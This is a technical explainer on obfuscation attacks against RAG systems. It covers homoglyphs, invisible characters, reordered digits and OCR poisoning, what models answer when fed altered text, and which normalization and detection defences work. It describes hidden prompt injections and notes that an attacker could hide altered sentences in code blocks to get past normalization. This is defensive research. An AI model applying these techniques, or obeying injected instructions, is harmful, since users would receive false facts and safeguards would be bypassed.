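Suppose a customer asks, "When are refunds paid?" and the search returns an altered version of the refund sentence. These invented examples illustrate what the model may do:

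| Outcome | Text the model receives | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reads through the change | "Refunds" with a Cyrillic е | "Within 30 days." |
| Omits the fact | Refunds are paid within days. | "The policy doesn't give a time limit." |
| Gives a wrong value | Refunds are paid within 03 days. | "Within 3 days." |
| Answers from its training | Unfamiliar look-alikes in place of "30" | "Shops usually pay refunds within 5 to 10 working days." |
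| Reports that the text is unreadable | Several marks on every letter and digit | "I can't read the refund period in this policy." |

The same text can lead to different outcomes across models, or across runs of one model. Many RAG systems instruct the model to use only the passages it receives, which should make it answer from training less often and give replies such as "not stated" more often.

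The last outcome harms the customer least, because it gives them a reason to open the policy. An omission is more misleading, since the customer may conclude that the shop has no time limit. A wrong value or an answer from the model's training data looks like any other answer. A link to the policy makes it more convincing, although a customer who follows the link will see "30 days".

An attacker who only wants to hide the refund period succeeds with any outcome except the first, but one who wants the assistant to state a particular false period needs the third.

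### Tests of complete RAG systems

After testing data loaders, Castagnaro and colleagues tried their attacks on six complete RAG systems. Some were pipelines they could inspect, and others were commercial services that showed them only the answers, including Google's NotebookLM and OpenAI Assistants. In the abstract, they report "high success rates" and write that the attacks got past filters and silently damaged the output.

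The abstract gives no figure for the complete systems and doesn't separate obfuscation from injection. According to *Enterprise AI Security Analysis*, a summary of the paper by the consultancy OwnYourAI, the researchers scored the attacks on these systems out of 10. If each score is the number of successes in ten attempts, a score of 7 would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

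OwnYourAI mentions the 74.4% success rate in the same sentence as NotebookLM and OpenAI Assistants, but that rate comes from tests of data loaders. The summary adds that homoglyphs succeeded against every loader. In that test, an attack succeeds if the loader returns "Rеfunds" with a Cyrillic е, even if a model then reads the word correctly and gives the right answer. The loader results therefore don't measure the effect on answers.

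Injection and obfuscation also need separate scores. If an attacker injects a sentence offering refunds within 90 days, a tester can count how often the answer contains "90". Obfuscation often succeeds when the original figure, "30", is missing from the answer, but a system can also omit it for unrelated reasons, such as a poor search. A fair test therefore compares how often "30" is missing when the same question is asked about the altered document and an unaltered copy.

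When an answer from a commercial service omits a number, the tester also can't tell from that alone which step failed. The loader may have dropped the number, the search may have missed the passage, or the model may have misread it. If the tester uploads only one short document, the search has few passages to choose from, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen in a collection of thousands of documents.

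The experiment's results apply to products as they were in 2025. Google and OpenAI have released new models since then, and Li warns that vendors can change without notice how their products read files.

### GPT models and altered program code

Tests that give altered text directly to a model remove the uncertainty about loaders and search. Wen, Zhu and Chen (2024), in *What You See Is Not Always What You Get*, tested three OpenAI models this way, using JavaScript solutions to 300 programming problems. They gave each model a problem description and a solution, and asked it to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the two matched. The correct answer was always "Yes".

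The researchers altered the code in four ways. They reversed part of it behind right-to-left overrides, inserted zero-width non-joiners, added letters followed by backspace characters, or substituted homoglyphs. The changes began at the start of the code and covered between 20% and 100% of it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the lowest and highest levels:

| Change | GPT-3.5, June 2023 | GPT-3.5, January 2024 | GPT-4o, May 2024 |
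|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering | 72.7 to 16.3 | 46.3 to 22.0 | 0.7 to 2.3 |
| Invisible characters | 65.7 to 47.7 | 66.3 to 56.7 | 1.3 to 0 |
| Deletions | 60.3 to 15.3 | 34.7 to 11.3 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Homoglyphs | 86.7 to 67.7 | 84.0 to 64.3 | 1.0 to 0.3 |

Homoglyphs did the least damage to the GPT-3.5 models' answers, but the comparison is uneven because this technique changed fewer characters than the others. The homoglyph percentage applied only to characters that have a suitable look-alike.

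GPT-4o, the newest of the three, answered "Yes" to only 51 of 6,000 altered prompts. Wen and colleagues suggest that OpenAI had added safeguards that detect special characters and make the model answer "No". They acknowledge that their test can't establish why the model gave that answer.

Another explanation is that "No" was a reasonable answer. A Cyrillic letter inside a JavaScript keyword such as "return" stops the program from running, so the altered code arguably no longer did what the description required. The test can't distinguish between a model that misread the code, one that read it correctly and judged it broken, and one that rejected it for containing strange characters.

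All three models answered "Yes" every time the code was unaltered, but this is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems. The researchers only used code that matched its description, so a model that always answered "Yes" would also have scored 100%. They also report a confidence score, which largely repeats the accuracy results because it subtracts 100 points for each wrong answer. This penalty makes all of GPT-4o's scores for altered code negative.

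OpenAI has since replaced these models. Even the lightest alteration was also heavy compared with the refund example. Changing 20% of the refund sentence would alter six characters, whereas a single homoglyph changes one.

### Filling gaps from training

By 2026, leading chat models could often understand familiar text despite homoglyphs. In *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*, Alexander, Juneja and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop students from copying homework questions into chatbots. One question asked whether the product of a nonzero rational number and an irrational number is irrational. ChatGPT and Gemini still answered it correctly after the researchers had altered nearly every character, which made the question hard even for people to read.

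The researchers suspected that the models were recalling the question from textbooks and websites in their training data. To check, they deleted the word "rational" from "nonzero rational number" without using any homoglyphs. The models put the word back and proved the textbook version.

That repair led the models to reply, incorrectly, that the statement was true. Without "rational", the statement is false, because the square root of 2 is an irrational number that gives 2 when multiplied by itself.

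Alexander and colleagues then changed the question to ask about 7x instead of x, and replaced the 7 with a look-alike that Gemini hadn't recognized. ChatGPT ignored the character and proved the statement for x instead of 7x. Its conclusion was still correct, because 7x is a nonzero rational number whenever x is.

The researchers report that a few changes were enough to make the models fail on all 69 problems in their evaluation, none of which included diagrams. They chose homoglyphs that the models had failed to identify and reworded questions where necessary, so the result doesn't measure how often an arbitrary homoglyph causes an error.

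A model is unlikely to know a particular shop's returns policy well, but it is familiar with returns policies in general. Suppose a shop pays refunds within 45 days and an attacker makes the number unreadable. A model might answer "30 days" because many policies use that figure. If the shop's period really were 30 days, the same guess would be correct, and a tester might conclude that the model had read the altered digits. Tests of altered numbers are therefore more informative when the correct value is unusual.

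### Ordinary text with the wrong content

Some alterations leave no strange characters in the extracted text. When a loader removes the bidirectional controls from a reordered number, the model receives ordinary digits in the wrong order. An OCR error can have the same effect.

Li tested how GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 respond to text of this kind. The test files used hidden text, footers and number formats in Office documents instead of the five obfuscation techniques, so the results don't show how these models read a Cyrillic е or a zero-width space. They do show what the models do with a readable but false extract. Li gave each model only the extracted text and asked a neutral question:

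| Question | A person reads | Extracted text | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the total due? | $1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| What is the maximum safe pressure? | 80 psi | No limit | Not stated |
| Was the data transfer authorized? | Authorized | Unauthorized | Unauthorized |
| Has the organisation gained a security certification? | No certification | A false claim of one | Yes, with the name of the certification |

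All three models gave these answers in all ten trials, and they answered correctly whenever Li gave them text from an unaltered file. Another 28 altered documents misled the models in all 84 answers. The prompt for the pressure question told the model to reply "not stated" if the text gave no limit, so that test doesn't show whether a model would have supplied a typical pressure from its training without that instruction.

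None of the models flagged the extracted content as suspect, even when the total was a thousand times too high. Claude Opus 5.5 compared the total with the items on the invoice and concluded that the sum was right. The extractor had left the items unscaled too, so they added up to the false total.

Li also tested eight products as they worked in October 2026, using five kinds of altered file and ten trials for each. A trial counted as a success for the attack if the product adopted the false reading without mentioning any discrepancy. The attacks succeeded in 64% of the 400 trials, but the rates for products from the same company could be far apart:

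| Company | Chat assistant | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini, 100% | Antigravity, 22% |
| Anthropic | Claude, 80% | Claude Code, 24% |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT, 40% | Codex, 82% |
| Microsoft and GitHub | Microsoft 365 Copilot, 80% | Copilot CLI, 86% |

Li attributes these differences mainly to how each product reads files. Claude Code and Antigravity unpacked the Office file and inspected its parts, while Codex and Copilot CLI relied on standard text extraction. In one case, Antigravity reported that a spreadsheet cell displayed 1,000 but stored 1,000,000.

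The two columns aren't directly comparable, because the chat assistants received only the request "Summarize this file", while each agent received a task written for the document. Li also scored the assistants' answers with Claude Opus 5.5 and the agents' with fixed rules.

One of the five attacks resembles bidirectional reordering. A slide contained three text boxes that a person would read as "Contractor indemnifies Client", meaning that the contractor covers the client's losses. Many extractors returned the boxes in the opposite order, which reversed the obligation. Gemini, ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot adopted the reversed meaning in every trial, and Claude did so in five of ten. The reversed sentence was grammatical and used only the original words, so nothing in the text indicated an error.

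### What a stronger model can recover

If models keep improving, they might plausibly learn to repair damaged words without help from the rest of the system. A model that receives "R·e·f·u·n·d·s are paid" can work out the first word from its letters and the rest of the sentence, and in tests by Zhuo and colleagues, larger models within a family handled such noise better. Misread words are harder to correct, and in OHRBench, the benchmark of OCR errors, a larger model helped only a little.

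Numbers set a limit that doesn't depend on the model's ability. Suppose one shop's policy displays "14 days" but stores the digits as "41" inside an override, while an otherwise identical policy from another shop really promises 41 days. If the loader deletes the controls, it returns the same text for both. Using Li's notation for what a loader extracts (E) and what a person sees (H), and calling the files f and g,

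E(f) = E(g), but H(f) ≠ H(g).

A model that receives only this text and the question can't tell which file it came from. Let p(14) be the probability that it answers "14 days" and p(41) the probability that it answers "41 days". The first is its success rate on the altered policy and the second its success rate on the genuine one. It can't give both answers at once, so

p(14) + p(41) ≤ 1.

The text doesn't contain the information a model needs to tell the genuine policy from the altered one, so a model that is always right about the genuine policy will always be wrong about the altered one. Training a larger model doesn't change this.

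A careful model might flag the leading zero in "03 days" as odd, which would be more useful to the customer than answering "3 days". But the sentence alone isn't enough to determine whether the page shows 30 or someone wrote 3 with a leading zero, so answering "30" would be a guess based on typical refund policies.

A model could do better if the loader kept the override around "03", since current models can make use of some invisible characters. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) tested five frontier models and found that OpenAI's models tended to decode messages written in zero-width characters, while Anthropic's tended to decode tag characters. However, decoding a hidden message is a different task from reconstructing the displayed order of digits.

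Other text can also reveal the error. The policy might include an example of a customer who returns a coat on 1 June and is refunded by 1 July. A strong model might notice that this doesn't fit "03 days", unless the attacker also altered the dates. This check can fail when several numbers change together, as in the invoice that misled Claude Opus 5.5.

For these alterations, an image of the page is more reliable than the extracted text. Li tested this indirectly with Notion, a document application that lets users choose the language model behind its assistant. The attacks misled Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in every trial because both answered from the extracted text alone. Grok 4.6 resisted every attack because it also had a vision model read an image of the document. GLM-5.3 did this for only one of the five kinds of file, and the other four misled it.

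The choice of model mattered in Notion because the application could still access the original document. Many RAG systems keep only the extracted text in their index, so no model can check the original page.

A better answering model also can't repair a passage that the search never retrieves. If the altered refund sentence ranks below the passages that the system selects, the model receives neither "Rеfunds" nor "30 days". If the system lets the model search again, a query such as "paid within 30 days" could match the undamaged words. But an outdated policy that clearly answers the question gives the model no reason to search again.

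## Detecting and undoing the changes

A RAG system can undo many altered characters before it builds the search index, but no single remedy works against all five techniques.

### Which remedy restores which version

The table shows whether each remedy restores the refund sentence. In the last column, the page is a scan that shows "30", but an attacker has changed the pixels so that OCR reads "80".

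| Remedy | Zero-width space in "Refunds" | Cyrillic е in "Refunds" | Dot below the e | "30" stored as "03" | "30" that OCR reads as "80" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFKC | No | No | No | No | No |
| Removing zero-width characters | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Skeleton (UTS #39) | Yes | Yes | No | Only in one version | No |
| Removing combining marks | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Recomputing display order | No | No | No | Yes | No |
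| Rendering the page for OCR | Yes | Usually | Unreliable | Yes | No |

The skeleton comes from the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (UTS #39). To compute it, software splits accented letters into a letter and its marks, deletes invisible characters, and replaces every remaining character with the one that represents its group of look-alikes. If two texts have the same skeleton, they probably look the same. For text that mixes left-to-right and right-to-left writing, the Consortium defines a version that first puts the characters in display order.

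Skeletons are meant for comparison rather than reading. The Consortium's list groups the digit 0 with the capital O, so the skeleton of "30 days" is "3O days". It also maps m to "rn", which turns "payment" into "payrnent". Producing readable text requires a smaller table that changes foreign look-alikes and leaves ordinary English letters and digits unchanged.

Combined, the remedies can repair all four character changes. None of them recovers the "30" that OCR misread as "80", because "80" is ordinary text. Different OCR software might read the digit correctly, since Song and Shmatikov's altered images did not work against other OCR systems.

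### Two common mistakes

People often rely on NFKC to handle look-alikes, but it leaves a Cyrillic е unchanged, as does stripping control characters. Promptfoo's *Hidden Social RAG Injection*, a catalogue entry about attacks on RAG systems, mistakenly recommends these two steps for neutralising homoglyphs as well as zero-width characters.

The second step may not remove a zero-width space (U+200B) either. Unicode classes it as a format character (category Cf), so a filter that deletes only control characters (category Cc) leaves it in the text, as does NFKC normalization. Deleting category Cf removes it but leaves variation selectors, which Unicode classes as combining marks.

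*DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a study of AI-text detection, describes a pipeline with a separate step for each kind of change. The pipeline first uses a table to replace look-alike characters, because decomposing them doesn't repair them. It then removes combining marks and, later, every format character.

That last step also deletes bidirectional controls. Deleting them before working out the display order is the other common mistake, because a number displayed as "30" but stored as "03" then stays "03".

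The order of the other steps matters too. The Cyrillic letter ѐ (U+0450) decomposes into the Cyrillic е and a grave accent. If the look-alike table has no entry for ѐ and the pipeline applies the table first, the later steps remove the accent and leave a Cyrillic е in the finished text. Decomposing the text before applying the table avoids this.

### Where the software has to recompute the order

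The extracted text doesn't always contain the information needed to recover the display order. A web page can reverse digits with markup or styling, so the loader has to interpret these before it discards the tags.

An attacker can scramble the text extracted from a PDF without adding unusual characters, so a scan for U+202E (the right-to-left override) won't detect the change. *Complete Evasion, Zero Modification* (2025) describes an attack on AI-text detectors that reorders a PDF's drawing commands but leaves every character in the same place on the page. The page looks normal to a reader, but an extractor that follows the commands returns jumbled text, which the detector misclassifies as human writing. Sorting the characters by their position on the page can undo the scrambling, but only while the software still has the position data.

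*CrackedPDFs* similarly notes, in the case of hidden instructions, that flattening a PDF into plain text may remove the coordinates, fonts and drawing settings that would have explained why a passage was suspicious. The loader should therefore be the component that recomputes the order.

### What the remedies damage

Every remedy also changes some legitimate text:

| Remedy | Original | Result |
|---|---|---|
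| NFKC | "30¹ days", where ¹ is a footnote mark | "301 days" |
| Removing U+200C | Persian *mi-khāham*, with the prefix and verb unconnected | The prefix and verb connect, which is a misspelling |
| Removing U+200D | One picture of a woman at a computer | A woman followed by a laptop |
| Mapping Я to R | Toys-Я-Us | Toys-R-Us |
| Removing combining marks | Vietnamese *mạ*, a rice seedling | *ma*, a ghost |
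| Putting all text in display order | A Hebrew word | The same word stored backwards |

The first row shows that normalization can create a false number even without an attacker. This happens when the writer uses the superscript character ¹ (U+00B9), which NFKC converts to an ordinary 1.

Removing combining marks is especially damaging in Hindi, where some vowels are written as combining marks. The word कुल (*kul*, "total") becomes कल (*kal*, "yesterday" or "tomorrow"). Deleting all format characters can also remove visible text, because Unicode puts a few Arabic signs in that category, including the one that marks the end of a verse in the Quran.

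Narrower rules reduce the damage. Software can keep U+200C between Arabic letters and U+200D between emoji, and delete both inside English words. It can map Cyrillic letters to Latin ones only where a word mixes the two alphabets, which leaves the Russian word сор alone. But this rule would miss a "paid" written entirely in look-alikes, and it would still change Toys-Я-Us. For reordered text, software can repair only text that uses override characters, so that ordinary Hebrew stays in the order people type and search for it.

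Such exceptions also let an attacker hide changes. Some Arabic letters never connect to the letter after them, so inserting U+200C after one of these letters has no visible effect. A rule that permits the character between any two Arabic letters would allow this, and a Persian word could become as hard to find as "Ref·unds".

### A separate copy for search

A system can avoid most of this damage by keeping two copies of each passage. It searches a heavily normalized copy and quotes from the original. For a Vietnamese returns policy, the two might look like this:

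| Copy | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Thời hạn hoàn tiền là 30 ngày. |
| For search | thoi han hoan tien la 30 ngay |

A Vietnamese reader would find a sentence such as "The refund period is 30 days" hard to read without its diacritics, but only the search software uses the stripped text, so customers never see it. Removing the marks does produce some irrelevant results, since a search for *mạ* also finds passages about ghosts (*ma*) and mothers (*má*). The system can reduce these by ranking passages higher when the original spelling also matches.

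Sparse retrieval suits this arrangement because it only compares words. An embedding model trained on ordinary Vietnamese may do worse on text without marks. For dense retrieval, it is probably safer to use a lighter clean-up, such as removing stray zero-width characters from English words.

The system also has to decide whether to give the language model the original or the cleaned copy. A capable model will usually understand "Rеfunds" in the original, which also keeps Persian spelling and Vietnamese tones intact. But a number stored inside an override, such as "03", is wrong in both copies unless the loader has already recomputed the order of its digits. That repair therefore belongs in the copy the model reads. The untouched file should be stored separately as evidence, so that an investigator can see which characters the software changed and where.

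### Why queries need the same treatment

A system that strips accents from the search copy must also strip them from queries. Otherwise, a Vietnamese customer who types "hoàn tiền" gets no match from an index that contains only "hoan tien", even if nobody has attacked the documents.

Cleaning queries also blocks the promotion attack that Boucher and colleagues demonstrated on search engines, in which people copy an altered word from a social media post. In one of their illustrations, the query looks like "dog" but contains a Cyrillic ԁ (U+0501) and a Greek ο (U+03BF), so it finds only the attacker's pages about dogs. With an altered spelling of "refunds", the possible results are:

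| What the system cleans | Customer types "refunds" | Customer pastes the altered spelling |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Misses the altered policy | Finds only pages with that spelling |
| Documents only | Finds the policy | Finds no match for the word |
| Documents and queries | Finds the policy | Finds the policy and other pages about refunds |

The same version of the rules must apply to queries and indexed documents. The Unicode Consortium keeps normalization stable, but it revises its list of look-alike characters. If a company updates the list for queries without rebuilding its index, some words that used to match may stop matching.

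### Reading the page instead of the characters

Rendering the page and running OCR avoids most of these decisions, because OCR works from the glyphs on the page rather than the stored characters. It also reads the displayed "30" when a false font draws a stored "90" as "30".

But OCR exposes the system to OCR poisoning, which can't affect a loader that reads a correct text layer. *When Vision Fails* showed that combining marks can also mislead OCR.

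OCR also introduces accidental errors. Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the OCR systems they tested was good enough to build a high-quality document collection for RAG. A company that switches to OCR to avoid rare attacks may therefore get worse answers about its ordinary documents.

### Comparing the text layer with OCR

A system can instead read a page both ways and look for differences. For a page that shows "Refunds are paid within 30 days.", the comparison gives:

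| Change | Text layer | OCR | Do they differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-width space | Ref·unds | Refunds | Yes |
| Cyrillic е | "Refunds" with U+0435 | "Refunds" with U+0065 | Yes |
| Dot below the e | Rẹfunds | Rẹfunds, Refunds or a misreading | Sometimes |
| Reordered digits | 03 | 30 | Yes |
| Altered pixels, correct text layer | 30 | 80 | Yes |
| Altered pixels, text layer made by the same OCR | 80 | 80 | No |
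| False text layer and matching altered pixels | 80 | 80 | No |

A difference between the OCR output and the text layer shows that something is wrong, but someone has to look at the page to tell which is right. The OCR output is correct if digits in the text layer were reordered, and the text layer is correct if pixels were altered. This check doesn't work on scans that have no text layer.

Many scanned PDFs have a text layer that OCR software added earlier. Running similar software again may repeat the earlier software's mistakes, so for these files, agreement between the text layer and the new OCR output is weak evidence that the text is correct. In the last row, the attacker has to do more work to make both readings wrong in the same way.

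The main practical problem is false alarms. If OCR misreads one character in 1,000 and the errors are independent, it will read a 2,000-character page without error only about 14% of the time, so an exact comparison would flag about 86% of harmless pages.

OCR programs also disagree about what text is on a page. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of scanned documents, compares Amazon's Textract with Tesseract. On pages showing file folders, Textract found no text in 54% of cases and Tesseract in 23%. On handwritten pages and advertisements, Tesseract found no text in 11% to 12% of cases and Textract in 2% to 3%. The comparison doesn't establish which program was right, because the extra words may be real text or marks the software misread as letters.

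Software can reduce false alarms by normalizing both readings before it compares them, so that accents, curly quotation marks and look-alike characters the system has already repaired don't count as differences. The remaining differences are more likely to affect an answer, especially those in numbers.

Some comparison methods ignore word order and check only whether the displayed and stored text contain the same words. They would miss a policy that displays "30 and 90 days respectively" but stores "90 and 30 days respectively".

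### A tool that uses the comparison

*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) uses this comparison to find hidden instructions in PDF and HTML files. It first looks for passages that resemble instructions to a language model, such as "give a positive review". It then renders only the part of the page where each passage should appear, runs Tesseract on it, and reports words that are in the file but not in the OCR output.

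Murray ran the tool on 3,257 papers accepted for a machine learning conference, which took an average of 68 seconds each on a laptop, or about 62 hours in total. It flagged three papers, all false alarms caused by OCR errors. It also found the hidden instructions in all 113 real documents Murray had collected for a separate test, and flagged none of six documents with visible instructions.

These results don't carry over to obfuscation. The tool only checks text that resembles an instruction to a model, so it never checks the refund sentence. Checking every sentence would raise the false-alarm rate above three in 3,257. The tool also ignores numbers when it identifies hidden text, so it would miss "03" in place of "30". Murray tested a malicious font, but it drew every character as a blank, not as a different letter.

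### Measured repairs and detectors

The best measurement of repairing characters comes from outside RAG. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tested a clean-up on texts used to evaluate AI-text detectors. They removed zero-width characters, replaced look-alikes with a table of 47 pairs, and applied NFKC:

| Alteration | Similarity to the original before clean-up | After clean-up | Documents restored exactly |
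|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-width characters | 0.000 | 0.999 | 97% |
| Homoglyphs | 0.118 | 0.988 | 31% |

The similarity score compares runs of three characters and has a maximum of 1. The other 3% of the zero-width documents differed from the originals only because NFKC had changed characters that were already there. A single unrepaired homoglyph prevents an exact match, so most of the homoglyph documents were nearly but not fully restored. A leftover homoglyph could still keep a sparse index from matching the word that contains it.

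Shill and Nandi also tried the Consortium's full list, which removed 98.0% of the substituted characters, compared with 61.8% for their own table. But it didn't restore the detectors' performance, and it made four of the nine detectors more likely to label human writing as AI-generated, even when the text was unaltered. Mappings such as m to "rn", which damage ordinary English, could explain this. A larger table is therefore not necessarily better for text that another model will read.

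Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, tested normalization in complete RAG systems. Their benchmark has 6,200 pages in the style of social media, with instructions hidden by five methods. They applied NFKC and stripped control characters, separately from a sanitizer that removes hidden HTML. The figures show how often the language model followed the injected instruction:

| Hiding method | No defence | HTML sanitizer | Normalization | All defences |
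|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-width characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Hidden HTML elements | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Average of all five methods | 24.9% | 13.1% | 21.3% | 4.7% |

"All defences" also includes a prompt that requires the model to cite a retrieved passage for every sentence. Normalization worked against zero-width characters but did almost nothing against hidden HTML, so a system needs to both normalize text and clean HTML.

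Normalization added only 5 milliseconds to a typical response time of about one second. With normalization and the sanitizer together, a ranking score that is 1 when the right passage always comes first fell slightly, from 0.462 to 0.450, and the share of questions the system could answer fell by about two percentage points. Guo and Wei don't report these effects by language, so we can't tell from these figures how normalization would affect Persian or Vietnamese documents.

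The benchmark measures only whether a model obeys injected instructions. A system could ignore all of them and still fail to find the refund sentence.

*CrackedPDFs*, a benchmark by Thienpreecha and Subramanian, also concerns injected text. They generated one-page PDFs and added hidden instructions to copies of them, for example in white or tiny type or beyond the edge of the page. They then trained a classifier on the PDFs' drawing instructions and extracted text. On 2,919 test files, it caught 971 of the 973 with injected text and wrongly flagged 78 of the other 1,946. PromptGuard, Meta's classifier, received only the extracted text and caught about a quarter.

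At a false alarm rate of 4%, the classifier would flag 400 files in a collection of 10,000 harmless ones. It also performed poorly on some hiding methods that weren't in its training data. For messages spelled out by the first letters of lines or words, it gave the injected file a higher score than its harmless counterpart in only 42% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. A Cyrillic е in normal black type has none of the placement or visibility signs that the classifier learned from, so the results give little indication of whether it would detect the altered "Refunds".

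Pajola's toolkit comes closest to a defence designed against obfuscation. It has a scanner for zero-width characters, homoglyphs, diacritics and bidirectional overrides, and a sanitizer that removes harmful content from files. Its documentation gives no detection rates, false alarm rates or examples of repaired text. The abstract by Castagnaro and colleagues reports only how well the attacks worked.

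### Attackers who know the defence

An adaptive attack is designed to get past a particular defence. Murray reports no test of PhantomLint against such attacks, and *CrackedPDFs* leaves adaptive attackers out of its scope. Shill and Nandi used ready-made alterations from existing datasets. An attacker who knew the 47 pairs in their table could choose look-alikes from outside it.

Guo and Wei tested adaptive instructions on 2,350 real web pages. These raised the attack success rate from 22.7% to 28.9% without a defence, from 19.1% to 22.2% with normalization, and from 4.3% to 5.4% with all defences. The attacks changed the injected prompts, but the study doesn't describe an attacker who chose new characters to get past the normalization.

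Their analysis of the remaining failures suggests that such an attacker might start with code blocks. Of the instructions that still succeeded after the defences, 31% involved zero-width characters or homoglyphs there. Normalization can miss these characters when the software preserves code exactly as written. If a loader makes the same exception, an attacker could put the refund sentence in a code block and style it to look like ordinary text.
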